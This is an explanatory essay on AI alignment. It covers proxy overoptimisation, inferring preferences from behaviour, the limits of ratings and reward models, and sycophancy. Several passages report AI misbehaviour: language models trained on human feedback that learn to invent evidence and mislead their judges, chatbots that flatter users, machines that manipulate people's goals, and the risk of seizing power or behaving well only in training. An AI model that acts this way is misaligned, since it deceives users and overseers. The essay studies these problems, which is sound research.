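The town example shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose the machine's proxy includes drains but gives them half the weight they deserve. The machine then spends 5.33 on roads, 5.33 on schools and 1.33 on drains, and true value is 5.77 out of a possible 6. Halving the weight reduces true value by less than 4 per cent, whereas leaving drains out reduces it by 18 per cent. These percentages stay the same with a budget a thousand times larger, so more power doesn't make every error fatal. A defender of fragility can answer that the town has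 only three goods, all known in advance, and that a superintelligence would find options nobody had considered when setting the weights.

Carlsmith's other objection is that the argument proves too much, since people's values also differ from one another. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily live in a simulated paradise, which Yudkowsky counts as a loss of nearly everything. If small differences in values are disastrous, then almost nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a persuasive book changes their values. One could accept that conclusion, but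 Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better with such power than the argument implies, and that this is some evidence against fragility for machines too.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a more exact argument for pessimism in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They first compare two robots. One moves at random, falls over and does no harm. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen objective, and it causes a catastrophe because it is competent enough to rearrange the world in ways nobody would want. They then ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to make a highly capable machine at least as safe as the first robot.

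The minimum information an objective must contain is roughly the number of bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the objective must cover. It must cover alternatives because any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of alternatives, which is more information than any designer could supply.

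The estimate depends heavily on the main theorem's assumption that learning one outcome is good gives the machine no information about any other. Real preferences carry over between similar outcomes, so someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues also consider a version in which outcomes fall into clusters of equal value. They argue that the number of alternatives stays just as large, but this depends on assuming that all the outcomes in a cluster are equally attainable. A broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" contains many outcomes, and a capable machine could nearly always reach one of them. The theorem shows that catastrophe follows if the value of one outcome is a poor enough guide to the value of others, but it doesn't establish how good a guide it is for real preferences.

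It also applies only to objectives that judge outcomes. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks the fragility debate goes wrong by focusing on such objectives. He grants that alien or slightly flawed values would be a problem in a machine that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, but he argues that nobody needs to build one. He thinks the aim should be a machine that follows instructions safely, which depends mostly on whether it rejects dangerous options, such as seizing power or escaping control, when they arise. The machine could reject them for strange reasons and still be safe, as long as it rejects them every time. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are often reliable enough to use.

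This requires only ruling out certain actions, which is a smaller task than describing everything people value. But a machine with even some long-term goals may look for the nearest harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, and also the danger that a machine behaves well in training but differently the first time it matters. He considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such restraint in machines smarter than people, though he thinks it less hopeless than Yudkowsky does.

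### Optimising less

If the harm comes from optimizing a proxy too far, designers can optimize it less. In the town, stopping early is the smaller mistake. A machine that stops at 2, 2, 8 loses 0.34 compared with the best split, while one that continues to 6, 6, 0 loses 1.10.

Engineers already do something similar when they train language models, often subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, however little information an objective contains about people's preferences, there is some proxy and some level of optimisation that does better than acting without any information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, but it doesn't give designers a way to find that level.

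A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, sets the limit differently. It picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of plans that a person might have come up with, instead of choosing the best one. No plan is then more than a hundred times as likely as it would be from a person, so a disaster that a person would be very unlikely to cause stays fairly unlikely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can pursue its proxy without harm if it keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out fixed. But the town's machine would then have to leave 10 units in the drains, and could not improve on its starting budget. Letting a person revise the proxy as the world changes achieves more. Each revision names the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person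 to keep up. In the town, the person would let the machine run to 4, 4, 4 and then stop it. If the robot might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

Refreshing a reward model with new human judgements follows the same idea. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a training run into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β*d* log *k* to the final gold reward. They assume each new reward model is as good as the last, but did not test this. But Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators can come to share blind spots over repeated rounds.

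All these methods give up some of what a powerful optimiser might achieve. Marklund and colleagues point out that superintelligence is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do, and that an objective based on outcomes can reward a cure for cancer without describing the cure. A quantilizer that chooses among plans a person might have proposed would never pick a cure that no person would have thought of.

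## Can a machine learn what people want by watching them?

People often act on wants they have never written down. A driver who lets another car merge shows the courtesy that engineers find hard to define. A machine might therefore infer what people want from what they do, without a written specification. Economists had a version of this idea long before AI researchers did.

### Revealed preference

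Economists once explained choices by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could measure. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He wanted to derive everything economists needed to know about demand from conditions on choices alone.

His main condition was consistency. If a shopper takes basket A when basket B costs no more, the shopper should not take B on another day when A is still affordable. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, so that someone who takes A over B and B over C should not take C over A.

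Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that anyone who meets these conditions behaves exactly as if they were maximising some utility function, whatever goes on in their head. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices, and economists now use functions of this kind to predict what people will choose when offered new options.

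A utility function inferred from a consistent smoker's choices ranks cigarettes highly even if the smoker longs to quit. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman, 2012) discusses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between two meanings of a preference ranking. A ranking can order options by how much the person expects to benefit, or it can simply represent the person's choices. The two rankings can differ even when nobody makes a mistake, as when someone gives money to strangers abroad without expecting to gain.

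*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It finds that most never define values and use preferences in their place, a habit it traces to revealed preference theory.

### Beliefs get in the way

Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. A machine that took this choice at face value would serve Sam more wasabi. Beck uses this example, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, to present a standard objection to revealed preference that Hausman has also raised. People choose based on both what they want and what they believe, so an observer can't infer their wants without knowing their beliefs.

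Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) grants that economists need to know something about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam's choice, for example, would be described as choosing what looked like avocado cream. According to Beck, Thoma requires a good description to fit what the person believes about the actions open to them and to include any perceived feature that would change the choice. A preference between options described this way can still be nothing more than a pattern in choices.

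In another of Thoma's examples, someone drinks coffee one day because they prefer the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. The choices look inconsistent until an economist redescribes the options as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea before a meeting". Beck objects that the features that change a person's choices are the ones the person cares about. Anyone who picks them out is already using information about motives, which revealed preference was meant to avoid.

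In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma answers that economists should describe options in whatever detail captures people's choices in the setting they are studying. They can then ask separately which mental states explain those choices. This is a reasonable way to forecast coffee sales, but it leaves open why a person chooses coffee, which matters most when a machine acts for that person. Beck points out that if we saw the coffee drinker only on ordinary days, a function that always ranked coffee above tea would fit every observation. A machine that relied on it would bring coffee before the first important meeting, even if the person wanted tea then.

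### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the AI version of revealed preference. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in 2000 with an algorithm that looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be the best available.

A machine could simply copy a person's behaviour, but it could hardly do better than that person and would have little guidance in unfamiliar surroundings. If it instead learned what a driver was trying to achieve, it could plan a route through a city the driver had never visited.

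Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding ten to each leaves the best action unchanged. But a commuter who passes a bakery every morning may love the smell of bread or may be taking the shortest route, and if the bakery moves, the two explanations predict different routes. Watching someone in enough different environments can resolve ambiguities like this, provided the person always chooses the best action for their own goals.

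People don't always choose well, so many researchers assume they are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose well but sometimes slip. In the common version, the probability of an action is proportional to e^*V*, where *V* is the action's value to the person. Suppose the person from the opening section, who wants to be asleep by eleven, scrolls until one on six nights out of seven. The odds of scrolling are six to one, so the machine infers that scrolling is worth ln 6, or about 1.8 units, more than sleep.

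This model treats mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over many observations. But a mistake that someone makes in the same direction every night doesn't cancel out. The machine counts it as a preference, and more nights of data only increase its confidence in that wrong conclusion.

### Goals or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational people are. They model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner *p*, which includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will, turns the reward into a policy π, the person's rule for acting. The machine sees only the policy, so any pair of planner and reward for which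 *p*(*R*) = π fits what it sees.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, to separate the problem of interpretation from any shortage of data. Even then, every reward is compatible with the observed policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward is.

The table applies this to the person who scrolls.

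| Account of the person | Goal | How they choose | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | To scroll | Always take the best option | More videos |
| Impaired | To sleep | Pursue sleep until the next video appears | A phone that locks at eleven |
| Perfectly irrational | The opposite of whatever they do | Always take the worst option | Reversing everything they do |
| Indifferent | None | Follow fixed habits | Nothing |

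All four accounts predict that the person will keep scrolling at eleven. More observations don't show which one is right, because each account can be adjusted to fit them. If the person sets a time limit on the phone at noon and overrides it at night, the rational account still fits if they value both setting limits and overriding them.

The machine could fall far short of the best possible result by the person's true reward, a shortfall called regret. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the machine does, its regret will be at least half the largest possible under some reward. Since every reward fits the behaviour, the machine can't rule that one out.

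### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this rule does not eliminate the theory that the scroller is perfectly irrational. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

Any account that fits, however sensible, already contains the person's policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. So the shortest program for a sensible account can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But anyone who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write an absurd account. For example, they can set the reward to 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. In symbols, with *K* for program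 length,

*K*(absurd account) ≤ *K*(any account that fits) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant. The absurd accounts are therefore among the simplest.

A sensible account is probably longer, because it must describe each human bias in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is longer, and they call this a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was a single character long.

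Neither the conjecture nor a better measure of length matters much when the goals are reversed. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, the signs cancel, so the new account predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as long, but its goals are the opposite. Suppose the sensible account is that a person wants sleep, plans well for it all day and gives in at eleven. In the reversed account, the person wants to be exhausted, works against that goal all day by planning for an early night, and achieves it at eleven. Nobody would believe the reversed account, but we can't reject it on grounds of fit or simplicity.

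### Who breaks the tie?

A friend of the person who scrolls could easily choose the second row of the table. The theorem applies to friends as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions, which the two call normative, concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting reasonably.

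A machine's answer depends on its starting assumptions. If it assumes that mistakes are random, it will conclude that the person wants to scroll. But researchers have built methods that look for particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. Suppose the person values an hour of videos at 3 and a good night's sleep at 5, but counts anything in the future at half its value. At eleven they prefer the videos, by 3 to 2.5. At noon, when both are in the future, they prefer sleep, by 2.5 to 1.5. A machine that assumed this bias, and saw the person plan an early night at noon and then scroll at eleven, could work out that if the videos are worth 3, sleep is worth between 3 and 6. It would still be assuming that the undiscounted values show what the person really wants.

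Examining how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a strong hand that only four tens could beat. The odds favor her, but Bob is playing so confidently that he may well have the tens. Alice stays in. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and trust his confidence. Her action fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, we would first have to find out which brain activity represented her chances of winning.

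In practice, the engineers who choose a model of human error supply the assumptions, so they decide whether a stranger's late nights count as a pleasure or a weakness. They could defer to common opinion, but people disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about gambles, their subjects disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

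This means that no observer can infer people's goals from their behaviour without making assumptions. The necessary assumptions may still be few and uncontroversial, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some simple ones will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. Few people would object to a machine that assumed nobody pursues the opposite of their own goals. It is harder to decide whether the machine should assume the scroller is rational or impaired, because real people of both kinds exist.

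### Chips, salad and scrolling

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) divide a user into an impulsive self and a patient, forward-looking self. They explicitly assume that only the patient self's preferences are the person's own.

"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. In the paper's model, the platform tries to make its users happy and fails only because it assumes they want whatever they consume.

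Each item on the platform, such as a video, has an average value *v* to the patient self, and watching it uses time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the patient self stays interested with probability *q*. Once that interest has gone, the impulsive self may keep the user there anyway, with probability *p* after each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". For a user who visits, the average number of items consumed, *T*, and the average net value to the patient self, *S*, are:

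- *T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- *S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the patient self wanted and the second covers the rest. The patient self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if *S* would be negative. In the table, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
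| At the start | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.90 | 0.85 | No visit | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the second row from the third. In both, visits grow from 10 items to 14, but one change makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the level where the user's net value is zero. Visits get longer as moreishness rises to that level, and any further increase makes the user quit altogether.

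Content that is hard to stop consuming can also be more enjoyable. In that case, longer visits are a good sign up to a point and a bad sign beyond it. A platform needs other evidence to find that point. It can ask users how long they would like to spend and compare their answers with how long they do spend. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer visits by fewer people suggest that users are staying longer than they want to. It can also insert a break into the feed. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

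But someone who loved the videos might also leave because the break was annoying. The evidence from breaks supports the impaired account only if we already accept the two-selves model, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not test on real users.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter, now called X, had inferred from its users' behaviour with what those users said they wanted. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes.

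In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user and hid them during collection. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Users then answered questions about each tweet, with all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

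The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers varied in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues registered these comparisons before collecting the data.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
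| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was of some use as a guide, since users liked the tweets it selected very slightly better overall than those in a chronological feed. But a chronological feed makes no attempt to pick tweets the user will like, so a system with so much data should beat it easily. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that relied on time spent would have judged the ranking a success.

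Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, and users felt happier.

Almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided. But that preference for civility came from the researchers rather than from the users' ratings.

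The analysis of the third feed was exploratory and had very few tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement ranking had already picked. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

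### What can behaviour establish?

Behaviour is good evidence of what people will do in similar circumstances, and often that is all a machine needs. It can also reveal a conflict, as when someone sets a limit at noon each day and overrides it that night. A machine can even estimate how much people value each option, given a defensible assumption about which mistakes they make.

Learning what people want by watching them gets harder when a machine must judge outcomes that nobody has had the chance to choose. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out that people vote because of their preferences about who wins, but no voter chooses the winner. Past votes help to predict future ones only as evidence of what voters think of the candidates and their policies. A powerful machine would have to make many decisions about cures, cities or institutions that don't yet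 exist, with no record of anyone choosing between them.

A machine that acts as well as watches can change the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. They describe how this could go further if a machine assigns even a small probability to people's altered goals being their real ones. The machine might then expect to do best by replacing goals that are hard to satisfy with easier ones. Afterwards the person's behaviour would fit the new goals perfectly, so an observer who saw only that behaviour would find nothing wrong.

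## Are people's statements and ratings a better guide?

Someone who scrolls until one in the morning can tell a machine that they want to be asleep by eleven. Their behaviour could not establish this without further assumptions. Developers of language models rely heavily on what people tell them, mostly in the form of ratings. But answering a question is also a kind of behaviour, and the answer depends partly on how the question is asked.

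### One preference, two answers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

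Someone who prefers one of two bets should also want more money for giving it up. But 127 of the students asked a higher price for the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Most students never described a preference as slight, so they weren't simply indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but give the odds more weight when they choose. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, later tracked the eyes of 24 people playing for real money. The participants looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing.

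Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a repeat of the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where 87 per cent of the people who chose the safer of two bets put a higher price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to discredit the finding by testing 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

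People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. They may accept an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but refuse it when told that 10 per cent die. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. He quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, who compared this to a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

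Lichtenstein and Slovic designed their bets to be almost equally good, so their results don't show that every preference is this fragile. Nobody would sell a chance to win $400 for less than an equal chance to win $4. But developers often ask raters to compare answers of nearly equal quality. Raters could then pick one answer as better but give the other a higher score, and developers would have no independent way to tell which ranking is right.

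What people say also differs from what they do when money is at stake. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid. The stated amounts were about twice as high on average (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Economists treat the payment as the true figure. That makes sense for predicting sales, but someone who promises $20 to a charity and gives $10 may wish they were more generous.

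### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn raters' choices into a reward model's scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B):

*P*(A beats B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

Under this logistic function, equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this fixes only the differences between scores, so a high score means only that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good.

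The same formula led a machine to infer from six late nights in seven that the scroller preferred videos to sleep. It treats disagreement as a sign that two options are close. If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the scores differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A small gap is reasonable if every rater finds the answers similar and wavers between them. But the gap is also 0.41 if 60 per cent of raters always want A and 40 per cent always want B.

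### Sixty raters against forty

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Suppose 60 per cent of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, but the average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

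The table shows what happens if the minority cares less about B.

| Minority's value for B | Raters who choose A | Reward model's lead for A | Average value of A | Average value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The second and third columns never change, so nobody can tell from the comparisons whether A or B has the higher average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any method, with any number of comparisons, will rank the options in a different order from their average values for some group of raters.

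They illustrate the harm with a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

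With more than two options, the scores can also depend on which other options developers include. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks options by their average win rate, much like a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose developers add C, a slightly worse version of B. The majority ranks the options A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B and 60 per cent with C. B wins only 40 per cent of its comparisons with A but all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model now scores B above A, although no one's preference between them has changed.

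Raters can exploit this. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and A comes top again.

None of this matters much when raters disagree only because of random errors. If the errors are equally likely and equally large for every option, comparisons generally recover the order of average values. But the average isn't always the right target. It gives more weight to people with intense preferences, which helps the students who need the grant but could also let a few fanatics decide the outcome.

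Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. The AI company Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a set of ratings in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness ratings gave the harmful answer the higher score in 3.7 per cent of cases. The model trained on both kinds of ratings did so in 25.1 per cent, because the harmful answers often looked helpful.

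Their partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for a reason missing from the data. When one version judged answers by the bottom of their range, it preferred harmful answers 13.4 per cent of the time, down from 32.1 per cent, and judged helpfulness just as accurately. In the college example, the method could flag answers about the grant as contentious. Someone would still have to decide whether to show them, and the cautious choice might be to leave them out.

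### When raters reward what pleases them

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

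In trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. The company began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But it does show that users in a trial can approve of a model that its developer soon judges to be harmful.

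Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had voted that they were. Eleven leading models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

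In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than those who got the other version, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference in rated quality at 9 per cent.

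Nobody could check who was at fault in these conflicts, so some people may have deserved the reassurance. But the effects were larger in two experiments where participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. A developer who trained on these participants' ratings would reward the answers that made them less willing to apologise.

### When raters can't tell

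Ratings can also fail on questions with a definite right answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 45 people to judge the results, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The judges didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

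| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs became barely more correct. In the first row, the judges ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers more than half the time. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but the question-answering models had learned to invent evidence or pick it selectively, and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that the judges tended to try.

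The judges had limited time, and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour for each answer. In the programming task, the reward also came from two simple tests instead of human ratings. Wen and colleagues had found that these tests matched people's judgements almost as well as people matched one another. The models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. A more capable model might make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

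This goes beyond the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because here the training also made people's own judgements less accurate.

### How much flattery comes from ratings?

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on human ratings. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training harder on the reward makes a model more sycophantic if flattering answers are overrepresented among its highest-scoring answers. Whether this condition holds depends on the ratings, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that blaming sycophancy on the ratings is too simple.

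Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of ratings. They used an AI grader to measure how much each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Ratings | Who gave them | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
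| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. A rater who prefers an answer that confirms a true statement isn't rewarding flattery, although a reward model might still learn from such choices to favour agreement. The differences were larger for some kinds of claim. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This fits Slovic's view, since what people seem to prefer depends on who asks them and what the task is. But the raters and the conversations also differed, so we can't tell how much the question raters were asked contributed.

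Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined when sycophancy appears in training. They tested three openly documented models on three measures after each stage. After learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, it reduced the share of correct answers abandoned under user pressure from 53.4 to 48.0 per cent.

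This is good evidence that ratings aren't the only source of flattery, or even the main one, in models like these. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to flattery, because the three models were small and none of them learned from the reactions of a chatbot's everyday users. Some of the flattery in example answers could also come from ratings indirectly, because developers often use existing models to write the examples, and those models may have had preference training themselves.

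### What better feedback can repair

Better questions can reduce the gap between what people say and what they do. According to Crane, warning people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay reduced the gap by 41 per cent. Stressing that their answers mattered reduced it by 95 per cent, and asking how certain they were reduced it by 99 per cent.

Asking raters how much better one answer is, not just which is better, could also recover the strength of feeling that comparisons leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical values recovers the average, so it would put B first in the case of the sixty and the forty. But this method assumes that one rater's 10 means the same as another's, and it gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

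Using expert raters, or giving ordinary raters more time, mainly corrects factual mistakes. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed something that its trial users missed. Expertise helps less with preferences. A doctor can tell whether a chatbot has recommended the wrong dose, but not how bluntly a particular patient wants to hear bad news.

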